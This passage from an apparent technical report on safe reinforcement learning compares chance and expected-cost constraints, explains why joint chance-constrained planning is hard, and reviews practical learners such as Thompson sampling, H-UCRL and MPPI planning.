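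The survey has no separate entry for a per-step chance constraint, but its entry for expected cost per step covers it. If the safety cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one, its average at step k is the probability of being unsafe at that step. The constraint of Zhou and colleagues is therefore a constraint on expected cost per step with ξₖ = α. Although it is written with the symbol Pr, it controls an average, the share of unsafe steps, which is why it only weakly limits the probability that an episode contains a collision.

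According to Wachi and colleagues, almost-sure formulations usually make a system safer but worse at its task. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, however, so no policy for the robot on the line can satisfy a useful almost-sure constraint. A designer who wants certainty has to assume a largest possible disturbance, and the guarantee holds only if that assumption is correct.

An average is easier to compute and to learn from than a joint probability, so it is useful to know when a limit on the first also limits the second. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. If N is 0, nothing has failed. If something has failed, N is at least 1. So the indicator of failure, which is 1 when N ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise, is never larger than N. Taking averages on both sides gives

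Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = ∑ₖ Pr(cˢ(xₖ) < 0).

This is the union bound again, with an expected cost on the right-hand side. Wachi and colleagues use it to show that limiting the average number of unsafe steps to ξ also enforces a joint chance constraint with the same ξ. The reverse doesn't hold, and the inequality is trivial once ξ reaches 1, because every probability is at most 1. Zhou and colleagues allow 15 unsafe steps, which is far above 1.

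One can also say exactly how loose the inequality is. Episodes without failures contribute nothing to the average of N, so

E[N] = Pr(N ≥ 1) · E[N | N ≥ 1].

The bound overstates the failure probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in an episode that fails. For the robot that aims at 0.3 at every step, the average number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.41 and the failure probability is 0.33. The ratio is only 1.2 because a robot that lands beyond the wall aims back at 0.3 on the next step. A vehicle that leaves the road in 1% of its episodes and needs 60 steps to get back averages 0.6 unsafe steps per episode, sixty times its failure probability. To bring that average down to 0.05, it would have to leave the road in no more than one episode in 1,200, even though its original rate of 1% already satisfies a joint limit of 5%.

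The gap disappears when a system can fail only once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) treats failure as final. A walking robot that falls stays down for the rest of the episode, and the learner incurs a safety cost of 1 for the fall and nothing afterwards. N then counts falls and can only be 0 or 1, so its average equals the probability of falling. For machines that break on impact, a suitably defined expected-cost constraint can therefore be identical to a joint chance constraint. However, the paper discounts later steps, as much of reinforcement learning does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as a fall at the start.

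None of these formulas specifies which policies the constraint applies to. The survey separates algorithms that aim for safety during training from those that reach it only after learning has converged, and notes that the second group mostly uses cumulative costs. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real machine, a constraint that only the final policy satisfies doesn't limit how often the machine crashes under earlier policies.

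### Failing on purpose

In the formulation of Wagener and colleagues, a policy can receive a reward at every step before a fall but none afterwards, so falling never increases the total reward. The problem in this report instead minimises a nonnegative cost, so a fall can lower the total cost by ending the episode early.

Suppose that a collision ended the robot's episode and that no cost accrued afterwards. Staying at the target costs at least 0.01 per step because of the noise, or at least 3 over 300 steps. From x = 0.2, the control u = −0.5 would almost certainly drive the robot into the wall, at a cost of about 0.6. A policy that did this in a small fraction of episodes would have a lower expected cost than one that never did, and it would satisfy a joint chance constraint as long as the fraction stayed within the allowance. The incentive to collide disappears if the episode continues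 after the collision and the robot keeps accruing cost for its distance from the target.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) analyse this behaviour with a one-step example in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. A system starts in a safe state and has two possible controls. The first has zero cost and leads to certain failure. The second has a cost of 1 and leads to safety or failure with equal probability. The designer requires at least a 25% probability of safety, which corresponds to α = 0.75.

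Let p be the probability of choosing the second control. The expected cost is p and the probability of safety is p/2, so the admissible choice with the lowest expected cost is p = 0.5. The optimal policy therefore tosses a coin and, on tails, chooses the first control, which is certain to fail. It is safe 25% of the time at an expected cost of 0.5. Always choosing the second control would double the probability of safety to 50%, at an expected cost of 1. A successful run costs 1 under either policy, so the coin toss lowers the cost only on runs that fail. Two thirds of its failures come from choosing the first control.

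The coin toss is typical of joint chance constraints. Schmid and colleagues (2023) show that an optimal policy can always be built by choosing at random, once at the start, between two deterministic policies. The small example shows why. If the controller earns a bonus λ for staying safe, the second control has a net cost of 1 − λ/2, so it is never worth choosing when λ is below 2 and always worth choosing when λ is above 2. The probability of safety therefore jumps from 0 to 50%, and only a mixture gives 25%. The optimal policy also has to remember whether the episode has already had a failure. A joint constraint treats an episode with one collision the same as an episode with a hundred, so after the first failure the bonus is lost and the policy minimises cost for the remaining steps without regard to safety.

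The 2026 paper also simulates a delivery robot that must reach a target with a probability of at least 60%, using as little actuation as possible. Under the standard optimal policy, the robot gives up on some deliveries and otherwise takes a long, safe route. Under the paper's alternative, it always tries to deliver and accepts riskier manoeuvres. Over 1,000 runs, successful deliveries had an average actuation cost of 21.8 under the standard policy and 19.7 under the alternative.

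A comparison on four other layouts shows this behaviour in the cost of failed runs. Where the short route leads through a narrow slit, the standard policy's failed runs cost only 0.68 on average, because the robot hardly leaves its starting point, while its successful runs cost 16.23. With the alternative, failed runs cost 6.75 and successful ones 14.31. The standard policy still has the lower average cost over all runs, at 9.46 against 11.39, so it solves the problem it was given, and the flaw is in how that problem was formulated.

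These simulations use known dynamics in two dimensions, and they count a robot that fails to arrive within 15 steps as unsafe. Most of the deliberate failures are parked robots, which are less alarming than crashes. But the same incentive to fail deliberately exists wherever failure stops costs from accumulating. Whether it matters depends on the application. Schmid and colleagues accept the trade in a building that gets somewhat too warm in summer, since the temperature can come down again and the saving is real. An airline would not count the fuel that a crashed aircraft no longer burns as a saving.

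Their remedy is to count only the cost of safe trajectories. The obvious version, which sets the cost of every failed run to zero, makes matters worse. In the one-step example it gives the coin toss a cost of 0.25 and the policy that always tries a cost of 0.5, so the coin toss still wins. More generally, a controller that was having an expensive run could erase the expense by crashing. Schmid and colleagues therefore give each trajectory a weight a between 0 and 1, which the optimiser chooses along with the policy:

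minimise E[a · cost] subject to E[a · 1{safe}] ≥ 1 − α,

where 1{safe} is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 for any other. Failed trajectories get the weight 0. Safe trajectories that turn out too expensive may get it as well, and they then count towards neither the cost nor the required probability, so the controller has nothing to gain by crashing them.

In the one-step example, a policy that always chooses the second control, with a weight of one half on the safe outcome, has a cost of 0.25 and meets the constraint exactly. The coin toss, with full weight on its safe outcome, has the same cost. The reformulation removes the advantage of deliberate failure but leaves the two policies tied, even though one is safe twice as often as the other. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to choose among tied policies, and report no measurable ties in tasks with more than a few steps.

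## Why can the problem not be solved exactly?

The robot on the line has one control and one unknown number, so its problem can be solved by hand. Zhou and colleagues call the general problem "often intractable" and later "usually NP-hard", without a proof. These descriptions cover four separate difficulties. Choosing the policy and the model together means searching a huge number of candidates. The probability in the constraint is hard to optimise even for a known system. The constraint applies to the real machine, whose true dynamics are unknown. Every control also affects what data the learner will have later. A faster computer would ease the search and the probability calculation, but it would not reveal the true dynamics.

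### Choosing the policy and the model together

Suppose there is a single step and the cost is linear in the next state, aᵀx' for a fixed vector a, plus a constant if needed to keep it positive. Under the model W, the expected cost is aᵀ(f̂ + Wφ), because the noise averages to zero. For each control, solving the joint problem requires minimising this expected cost over the confidence set ‖(W − W̄)Σ^(1/2)‖ ≤ β.

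Any W in the set has the form W̄ + DΣ^(−1/2), where D is a matrix with norm at most β. Only the term aᵀDΣ^(−1/2)φ depends on D. Such a matrix can turn the vector Σ^(−1/2)φ in any direction but can stretch it by a factor of at most β. The lowest value comes from turning it directly against a at full stretch, which gives

aᵀ(f̂ + W̄φ) − β‖a‖√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

This is the estimated cost minus a multiple of the uncertainty. The square root also determined the width of the robot's error bars near the wall.

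The minimum over models has a simple formula, so the difficulty is in finding the minimum over controls. Suppose the features are the controls themselves, each between −1 and 1. The square root is then a measure of length, which is convex (bowl-shaped). Subtracting it from a linear function gives a concave (dome-shaped) function, whose minimum over the box of allowed controls is at one of the corners.

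A vehicle with two motors is enough to show the effect. Let the cost be 3 + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, with estimates of −0.3 for w₁ and −0.5 for w₂, and let β be 1. Both motors had the same setting in most of the past data, so they provide little information about opposite settings. A matrix Σ⁻¹ with 1 on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere represents this uncertainty.

| Controls (u₁, u₂) | Estimated cost | Uncertainty | Optimistic cost |
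|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.2 | 0.63 | 1.57 |
| (1, −1) | 3.2 | 1.90 | 1.30 |
| (−1, 1) | 2.8 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| (−1, −1) | 3.8 | 0.63 | 3.17 |

The best controls under the best-fitting model are (1, 1), while the optimistic learner chooses (−1, 1). Every corner except (−1, −1) is a local minimum, where any small change to the controls raises the optimistic cost. A search that starts at (1, 1) and only moves downhill therefore stays there, at a cost of 1.57, and never reaches (−1, 1), where the cost is 0.90.

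With 30 bounded controls there are 2³⁰ corners, about a billion. A computer can still check that many, but each extra control doubles the number, and with 60 controls there are more than 10¹⁸ corners.

Neither rival objective has this problem. Averaging over the posterior leaves a linear function, so the best setting for each motor is at one end of its range. The worst-case objective adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it, which gives a bowl-shaped function whose minimum standard methods find quickly. Thompson sampling, which draws one model at random, needs only one linear optimisation per step if the learner can sample from its posterior, according to the lecture post *bandit theory part ii* (2016).

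Probably no method can always find the best corner quickly. A class of problems is NP-hard if a fast method for all of its members would also give fast methods for a long list of notorious problems, for which nobody has found one. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kakade and colleagues state that optimistic planning is NP-hard in general, citing Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*. That paper studies a problem without dynamics, in which a decision maker repeatedly chooses a vector from a given set and incurs a loss that is, on average, an unknown linear function of the vector. Its main theorems are upper and lower bounds on regret. The hardness arises in the algorithm with the better bound, which has to minimise the formula above and may be intractable when the allowed vectors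 form a shape with flat sides, such as a box. Dani and colleagues also give a version that runs fast on such shapes, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of dimensions. The episodic control problem is at least as hard, since an episode may consist of one step.

One can also derive the hardness from the maximum cut problem, a classic NP-hard task. Given a network of nodes and links, divide the nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Give each node i a control uᵢ, equal to 1 in one group and −1 in the other. Then (uᵢ − uⱼ)² is 4 for a link between the groups and 0 for a link within a group. Now let all the estimated effects be zero, and let the past data be such that

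φᵀΣ⁻¹φ = ∑ (uᵢ − uⱼ)² + μ∑ uᵢ²,

where the first sum runs over the links and μ is a small positive number. The second sum is the same at every corner. The optimistic learner picks the corner with the greatest uncertainty, and that corner is the maximum cut. A fast method for every one-step problem of this kind would therefore solve maximum cut as well.

NP-hardness describes the worst cases in a class of problems, so "usually NP-hard" is loose wording. The hardness also depends on having many controls. The machines that Zhou and colleagues simulate are controlled by either two velocity commands or one torque, so a single step involves at most four corners. For these machines, the difficulty comes from planning over many steps.

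Over several steps the unknown weights multiply themselves. If a system moves by x' = wx, its position after K steps is

x_K = wᴷx₀.

Suppose x₀ = 1, K = 2 and the cost is (x₂ − 0.49)². Since x₂ = w², the cost is (w² − 0.49)², which has two minima, at 0.7 and −0.7, with a local maximum between them. A longer horizon also makes the cost extremely uneven. After 150 steps, the length of an episode in the pendulum simulation, w = 1.05 multiplies the starting position by about 1,500, while w = 0.95 multiplies it by about 0.0005. For a search that adjusts w in small steps, the cost is almost flat near w = 0.95 and very steep near w = 1.05.

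Controls add further products. With x' = wx + u, the position after two steps is w²x₀ + wu₀ + u₁, so the best values of w and u₀ depend on each other. If the features are sines and cosines of the state, W appears inside them from the second step onwards, which produces ripples in the objective and more local minima.

Planning can still be hard when the model is fixed. Luo and colleagues note that planning under their safety condition may be non-convex for a given model W if the barrier function is nonlinear. Many practical planners exist for a given model, but Curi and colleagues point out that these do not generally solve the joint problem of choosing a policy and a model.

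Kakade and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming that the learner has an oracle that returns the exact minimiser over policies and models, and they prove their regret theorem for such a learner. Zhou and colleagues also assume an oracle for their regret bound, but they describe it as access to data from the environment. That is a different assumption, because a learner with more data would still have to carry out the minimisation.

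### Optimising a probability

Even if the dynamics were known, including the noise, checking the failure bound would require computing the probability that a given policy completes an episode safely. This probability is an integral over every possible sequence of disturbances. The simulated mobile robot has two coordinates and 300 steps, so the integral has 600 dimensions. A grid with ten values in each dimension would have 10⁶⁰⁰ points.

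Random simulation avoids the grid, and its accuracy does not depend on the number of dimensions. About 7,300 simulated episodes are enough to estimate a failure probability near 5% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. Smaller probabilities need more runs. Estimating a risk of 1 in 6,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 600,000. Checking one policy is therefore practical, but an optimiser has to compare many. If it reuses the same simulated disturbances for each policy, the estimated probability stays constant under small changes to the policy and then jumps when one more run fails, so the optimiser has no useful slope to follow.

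The set of policies that satisfy the constraint is also non-convex. In a convex set, any mixture of two members is also a member, which lets an optimiser improve a solution gradually without getting trapped. In the same simulation, one safe plan takes the robot 0.9 above the centre of the round obstacle of radius 0.6, and another takes it 0.9 below. Averaging the two plans, control by control, sends the robot roughly through the middle of the obstacle. A gradual search that starts with the upper route will not reach the lower one, even if the lower one is better. With ten obstacles that the robot can pass on either side, there can be 1,024 combinations of sides.

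Obstacles cause this trouble even without noise, and a chance constraint can cause it on its own. Suppose a gust is equally likely to come from the left or the right, and a vehicle survives if it has put at least one unit of effort into bracing against that side. If the required probability of safety is 50%, putting one unit into either side is enough, but putting half a unit into each fails against both gusts. More generally, the controller has to choose which disturbances not to protect against. If there are 100 equally likely disturbances and α is 5%, it can leave out any five, and there are about 75 million ways to choose them.

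*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) uses the occupancy measure to explain why a limit on expected cost is much easier to handle than a limit on the probability of failure. The occupancy measure lists how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state. Any expected cost is a weighted sum of the entries, so when there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, finding the best policy is a linear program, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation. The probability of a safe episode cannot be calculated from this list, because the list does not show whether the unsafe steps are spread over many episodes or concentrated in a few, so the optimiser has to follow whole trajectories.

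Wachi and colleagues describe joint chance constraints as "quite challenging to directly solve", and report that most earlier work relies on approximations or on assumptions such as known linear dynamics. The difficulty is an old one in optimisation. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, note that a chance-constrained problem may be computationally intractable even when the objective is convex and the constraints are convex for each value of the random disturbance. They replace it with a convex problem that a computer can solve efficiently and whose feasible set lies inside the original one. Any solution therefore satisfies the chance constraint, but the smaller set may exclude the best solution or be empty. Nemirovski's later survey, *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (2012), still describes such problems as intractable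 in general when taken "as they are".

Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, use an approximation whose price is easy to calculate. They require the constraint to hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance. For a flat boundary, such as a wall, the average position must then be at least

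√((1 − α)/α)

standard deviations from the boundary. With α = 5%, this is 4.36 standard deviations, compared with 1.645 for Gaussian noise, and the robot on the line would have to aim 0.44 metres from the wall instead of 0.16. With the limit of 1 in 6,000 that the union bound gave for each step, the margin would grow from 0.36 metres to 7.7. The extra distance does buy protection against noise that isn't Gaussian. But at such small probabilities, protection against every possible distribution leaves the robot no way to do its task.

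### A constraint on unknown dynamics

The approximations above require a known distribution, or at least its mean and variance. A learner has to estimate these, but the failure bound must hold under W*. Luo and colleagues say this is why standard planning methods cannot solve their problem directly, even though it looks like an ordinary constrained optimisation once W* is filled in.

Four recorded steps are too few to determine the true drift. Computing time is not the obstacle, because a computer can quickly work out the robot's risk for any given drift.

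Requiring safety for every W in the confidence set turns one constraint into infinitely many. For a single step with a flat boundary they collapse into one again. Let the safety function be aᵀx and the noise have standard deviation σ in every direction. With α = 5%, the cautious condition is

aᵀ(f̂ + W̄φ) − β‖a‖√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) ≥ 1.645σ‖a‖.

The left side is the same formula that made the optimistic cost hard to minimise, but the safety condition requires it to be large instead of small. When the controls enter linearly, this formula is concave, so the controls that keep it above a given level form a convex set. The cautious safety constraint is therefore easy to handle in a one-step problem, and the difficulty comes from the optimistic cost.

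The advantage disappears over several steps because the least favourable model then depends on the policy. A drift that is harmless on one route may push the machine into an obstacle on another. For every policy it considers, the optimiser has to search the confidence set once for the lowest cost and once for the highest risk, and both searches can have local optima.

The cautious problem may also have no solution. Before the robot has any data, it knows only that the drift is at most 0.5 in size. To keep the risk at 5% from x = 0.2 under every such drift, it needs a control of at least 0.464. If its motor can move it only 0.3 metres per step, no control it can apply is large enough. Without a limit on the drift, no motor would be strong enough. Luo and colleagues observe that an initial guess at the dynamics could be arbitrarily bad, which makes safe learning impossible without further assumptions.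 They therefore assume good initial data, which provides information that no algorithm could compute.

### Controls that are also experiments

Every control moves the machine and also produces an observation that changes what the learner knows. The problem of planning with both effects in mind is called dual control, a name the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced in 1960.

To plan exactly, one treats the learner's belief b, its probability distribution over W, as part of the state. Let V_j(x, b) be the lowest expected cost from step j to the end of training. It satisfies

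V_j(x, b) = min over u of E[ c(x, u) + V_{j+1}(x', b') ],

where b' is the belief after the learner has observed x', and the average runs over both the noise and the models in b. An informative control leads to beliefs b' with lower future costs, so the equation gives information exactly the value it has for the task.

The choice between the familiar route, at a cost of 10, and the untried side route is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the side route is equally likely to have any cost from 6 to 18. Trying it costs 2 more than the familiar route on average. With probability one third the side route is cheaper, by 2 on average, so the trial saves an expected two thirds of a unit in each later episode. The trial is worthwhile if more than three episodes remain after it. An optimistic learner tries the side route even in the last episode, when there are no later episodes in which to use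 the information.

The formula of Zhou and colleagues does not include this calculation. It selects a policy for one episode, regardless of how many remain, and uses optimism as a substitute for the value of information. Even solving the joint minimisation exactly would therefore not be the most efficient way to learn.

Exact dual control is infeasible because each belief consists of so many numbers. For the simulated mobile robot, with two state coordinates and 200 features, the estimate W̄ has 400 entries and the matrix Σ has 20,100 distinct ones. A table of V with only two values for each of these numbers would have 2^20,500 entries, and each of the 15,000 steps in 50 episodes would need its own table. Nakka and colleagues plan without such a table by adding a reward for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The designer then has to choose how to weight that reward against control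 effort, whereas solving the exact equation would determine the balance.

### What can be solved

Some structured cases avoid these difficulties. The best known is the linear-quadratic problem, in which the dynamics are linear in state and control and the cost is quadratic. When the dynamics are known, a short recursion computes the best policy, which is linear. Curi and colleagues report that Abeille and Lazaric (2020) proved that optimistic planning can also be solved efficiently in this case. The standard version has no limits on the controls, so there are no corners to search, but it also has no safety constraint.

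Small finite problems can include a constraint that depends on the whole trajectory if the state stores the relevant part of the past. For a joint chance constraint, a single flag that records whether a failure has occurred is enough. The failure probability is then the expected value of the flag at the end of the episode. If the transition probabilities are known and the policy may choose at random, the problem can be solved exactly as a linear program. A robot on a line with 100 positions, 300 steps and the flag has 60,000 combinations to consider. The method becomes impractical when the state has many coordinates. A drone with 12 coordinates, at 100 values each, has 10²⁴ states even without the flag.

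Lu and Yi extend the idea to unknown transition probabilities. Their constraint limits the probability that a discounted safety cost exceeds a budget d:

Pr( ∑ₜ γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where s is the state, a the action, γ < 1 the discount factor and δ the allowed probability of violation. In place of a flag, the state carries the remaining budget b. Each step subtracts its cost from b, and the constraint fails if b becomes negative. To keep the table finite, they round the starting budget down and every charge up, and stop after a number of steps beyond which the remaining cost is negligible. They set aside an allowance for that remainder, so these approximations can only make a policy look more dangerous than it is.

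Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the budget runs out, starting from state s at step h with b left. For a given policy, it satisfies

q(s, b, h) = ∑ P(s' | s, a) · q(s', b', h + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s', and b' is the budget after the charge for action a. At the final step, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Since the learner does not know P, Lu and Yi replace each average by its largest value over a confidence set for the next-state probabilities. The result is an upper bound on the probability of violation, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate. They build one confidence set for each pair of state and action, and reuse it for every time, every budget and every policy. This matters because the number of policies can be exponential in the size of the problem, and a separate test for each would require far too much data. Rewards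 get different treatment, with the best-fitting probabilities instead of the least favourable ones.

To find a policy within ε of the best one that satisfies the constraints with a margin ρ, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to

|S||A| · ( 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The term with ε is the cost of estimating rewards, and it depends on ε and γ in the same way as in problems without any constraint. The chance constraint adds only the term with ρ. Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same form. In the worst case, no learner can succeed with probability at least two thirds on substantially fewer samples, however much computing it does.

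With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the reward term is 4 million and the safety term is 1 million, so the constraint raises the total by a quarter. The safety term is the larger one only when ρ is below (1 − γ)ε, which is 0.005 here. A chance constraint can therefore make computation much harder than an expected-cost constraint does without requiring many more samples, unless the best policy is very close to the limit.

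The theorem concerns deterministic policies, which exclude the random choices that make a linear program possible. Lu and Yi assume that a planning oracle does the computation, returning a nearly optimal policy among those with a valid certificate. They state that this assumption does not make the optimisation solvable in polynomial time. Their second algorithm needs no oracle and improves a randomised policy by following gradients, but its guarantee is weaker. It reaches an approximately stationary point, which may not be the best policy, and it may return no policy if the safety check on fresh trajectories fails.

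A small test simulated a battery in a standard power network with 14 nodes and limited the probability of exceeding an overload budget to 15%. With 1,500 samples for each pair of state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy in its class in all 60. A comparison method limited the expected overload to 15% of the budget, which by Markov's inequality also keeps the probability of exceeding the budget to at most 15%. This method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Even with the true model it earned 4.455, against 4.464 for the best policy under the chance constraint, a loss of about 0.2%. In this network, the easier constraint lowers earnings only slightly once data are plentiful, and its main drawback is the number of samples it needs to return a policy.

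Two of the assumptions limit how far the sample bounds apply to a robot. The first is that each action can lead to only a fixed number of next states, whereas Gaussian noise can lead to any state. The second is that the learner can sample any state and action, including unsafe ones, as it could in a simulator. A real robot has to reach a state safely before it can collect data there.

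## How are the policy and the model chosen in practice?

Practical learners avoid minimising jointly over policy and model. Most choose a model first and then plan as if it were true. Any planner built for known dynamics can do the planning, so these methods differ mainly in the model they give it. In Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, the planner also ignores the safety constraint, and a separate step then corrects its controls.

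### Planning with the best guess

The simplest choice of model is W̄, the weights from the ridge regression. For the robot at x = 1 after its four recorded steps, this gives w = 0, and the best control is u = −0.35. Averaging the cost over the posterior gives the same control here, because uncertainty about w adds the same 0.0025 to the expected cost of every control. Curi and colleagues call both approaches greedy because neither accounts for what the learner might find out while acting.

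They also give a minimal case in which greedy planning goes wrong. An episode lasts one step, and the reward is the next state. The average reward over all models is then the predicted mean, so the width of the error bars has no effect. A learner that ranks controls by this average can keep repeating the first one that beat its prior guess, even if a much better one lies where the error bars are wide.

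Greedy planning can work well when the right data have already been collected. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson, 2023) studies dynamics of the same form, an unknown matrix times known features. Its learner uses a number of episodes only to collect data, then plans with the fitted model. In the paper's one-dimensional example, ten bumps disturb the motion, each only within 0.1 of its centre, and the target sits on one of them. Random controls almost never reach that bump. A learner that tries to measure all ten equally well spends most of its effort on the nine that the best policy never touches. The paper's method concentrates on the parameters that affect the final policy's cost, and it found a nearly optimal controller where the other two methods failed. However, this setting does not count performance during the exploration episodes,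 whereas regret counts every episode from the first.

### Drawing a model at random

Thompson sampling, named after a 1933 paper by William Thompson, makes exploration part of the task. At the start of each episode, the learner draws a model from the posterior,

W̃ = W̄ + σZΣ^(−1/2),

where Z is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers. It then plans as if W̃ were the truth. The draws scatter widely in directions with little data and hardly at all in directions with plenty.

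For the robot, w̃ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. A draw of 0.04 gives a control of −0.37, and a draw of −0.06 gives −0.32. If the true drift is 0, this randomness raises the average cost of the step by only about 0.001. After 100 recorded steps, the standard deviation of the draws is 0.01, so the control hardly varies.

The benefit is clearer for the untried side route, whose cost could be anything from 6 to 18. A draw falls below the familiar route's cost of 10 one time in three, so the learner tries the side route after three episodes on average, and the chance that it still hasn't tried it after ten is under 2%. An optimistic learner tries the side route immediately, while a greedy learner never tries it.

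The learner has to keep the same draw for the whole episode, because following one wrong guess consistently takes the robot further from places it already knows. If the robot drew a new drift at every step, the errors would partly cancel, and after ten steps their combined effect would have a standard deviation of 0.16 metres instead of 0.5.

The scale of the draws also matters. Kakade and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both write the covariance of the draws as Σ⁻¹, without the factor σ². This is the correct posterior covariance only if the noise has variance 1. In Zhou and colleagues' mobile-robot simulation, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so draws made using their formula as written would be spread a hundred times too widely.

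Kakade and colleagues multiply the covariance by a constant that they tune for each task. On two of their six standard benchmarks, an inverted pendulum and a reaching arm, the constant is 0, so the learner does no sampling. It still ranked first among eleven algorithms on both. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for Thompson sampling. The maze they built to require exploration is a better test, and there the best constant was 0.001. Tuning also requires trial runs, which could damage a real machine.

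### An imaginary control

Curi and colleagues found a way to plan optimistically with an ordinary planner. Suppose the model predicts the next state as μ(x, u), with error bars of half-width b(x, u). Any dynamics inside the error bars can be written as

x' = μ(x, u) + b(x, u)·η + ε,

where η lies between −1 and 1 and may depend on the state. With several state coordinates, each has its own η. The method, called H-UCRL for hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning, treats η as an extra control that costs nothing. The planner picks u and η together, and the machine carries out only u.

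For the robot, the error bars are ±0.1, so the imagined dynamics are x' = x + u + 0.1η + ε. From x = 1, the lowest cost comes from η = −1 and u = −0.30, the same answer as the joint minimisation over drift and control. The planner chooses η as well as u, which adds one control for each state coordinate. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 6 motors and 17 state coordinates, so the planner must choose 23 numbers per step. The search can still get stuck in local optima, but the regret bound for H-UCRL assumes the planner solves the enlarged problem exactly.

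Over several steps, the imaginary control is more optimistic than any single drift. Once the robot is near its target, the planner can use a model in which the floor tilts left whenever the robot is too far right, and right whenever it is too far left. The predicted cost of holding position is then about 0.011 per step, whereas the true minimum under the most favourable constant drift, zero, is about 0.016. This excess optimism also weakens the regret bound for H-UCRL, which contains a factor of the form aᴷ. Here K is the number of steps in an episode, and a depends on the width of the error bars and on how quickly they change between neighbouring states. With a = 2, this factor is about 1,000 for ten steps and about 10⁴⁵ for 150.

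### How the planner finds the controls

Once there is a model, something has to turn it into controls. Kakade and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both use model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, which Grady Williams and colleagues applied to aggressive driving in 2016. At each step of the episode, the planner

1. takes a provisional sequence of controls, usually the rest of its previous plan;
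2. makes many copies and adds random noise to the controls in each;
3. runs every copy through the model and adds up its cost S;
4. gives each copy a weight proportional to exp(−S/τ), where τ is a number called the temperature;
5. averages the copies with these weights to get a new plan.

The machine carries out the first control of the new plan, the planner observes the state that results, and the procedure starts again.

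Take the robot at x = 1 with a model in which w = 0, a plan of one step, and four sampled controls. With a temperature of 0.1, the weights are:

| Sampled control | Predicted cost, without noise | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 4% |
| −0.2 | 0.29 | 33% |
| −0.4 | 0.25 | 48% |
| −0.6 | 0.37 | 15% |

The weighted average is −0.35, which is the best control, although none of the samples had that value. With a temperature of 0.01, almost all the weight goes to the best sample and the result is −0.40. With a very high temperature, all samples count equally and the result is −0.30.

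The method needs no derivatives, so the cost and the model may have jumps, and a computer can simulate all the copies in parallel. But when two good plans pass an obstacle on opposite sides, averaging them can produce a plan that hits it. A low temperature reduces this risk because the best copy then gets most of the weight, but it also makes the plan depend on a few copies that scored well by chance.

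MPPI usually plans only part of an episode. In the pendulum simulation of Zhou and colleagues, it plans 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead in an episode of 150 steps. The objective J covers the whole episode, so a short plan can miss a manoeuvre whose benefit comes only after the plan ends. Kakade and colleagues set the planning length separately for each task. They sample 256 sequences of 10 steps for the inverted pendulum and 512 sequences of 110 steps for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Curi and colleagues instead add a learned estimate of the reward beyond the end of the plan.

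### Why the model uses Fourier features

A planner of this kind needs thousands of model predictions before each control. A full Gaussian process is too slow for that because its computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. The mobile-robot simulation of Zhou and colleagues has 50 episodes of 300 steps, which give 15,000 points, and the cube of 15,000 is about 3.4 trillion. With 200 features, the largest matrix has 200 rows no matter how long the robot trains, and the cube of 200 is 8 million.

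Thompson sampling adds a second difficulty, because a draw from a Gaussian process is an entire function, and a computer can generate its values only at the states the planner queries. Each new value has to be consistent with the earlier ones, so generating them gets slower as planning goes on. For this reason, Curi and colleagues call exact sampling intractable when states are continuous. In the feature model, by contrast, a draw for the mobile robot consists of 400 weights, which determine the function at every state.

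The features come from the kernel of the Gaussian process. A common kernel for inputs a distance r apart is exp(−r²/2). This is also the average of cos(ωr) when the frequency ω has a standard normal distribution. Random Fourier features estimate that average from randomly drawn frequencies, and their error shrinks only with the square root of the number of features. Quadrature Fourier features choose the frequencies and their weights by the rules of numerical integration. Three suitable frequencies (0, √3 and −√3) already give

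exp(−r²/2) ≈ 2/3 + (1/3)·cos(√3·r).

At r = 1, the approximation is 0.613 and the exact value is 0.607. At r = 3, the exact value falls to 0.01, but the approximation rises to 0.82 because cosines repeat. Two distant states would then be closely related in the model, and its uncertainty would be too small. Adding frequencies extends the range over which the approximation is accurate, but on a full grid each additional input coordinate multiplies the number of frequencies. With five frequencies per coordinate, a drone with 12 state coordinates and 4 controls would need about 150 billion combinations.

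In the pendulum simulation of Zhou and colleagues, the Gaussian process learned fastest, followed by quadrature and then random features, but it reached a lower final reward than the other two. So the models that need less computation sacrificed little performance on this small task.

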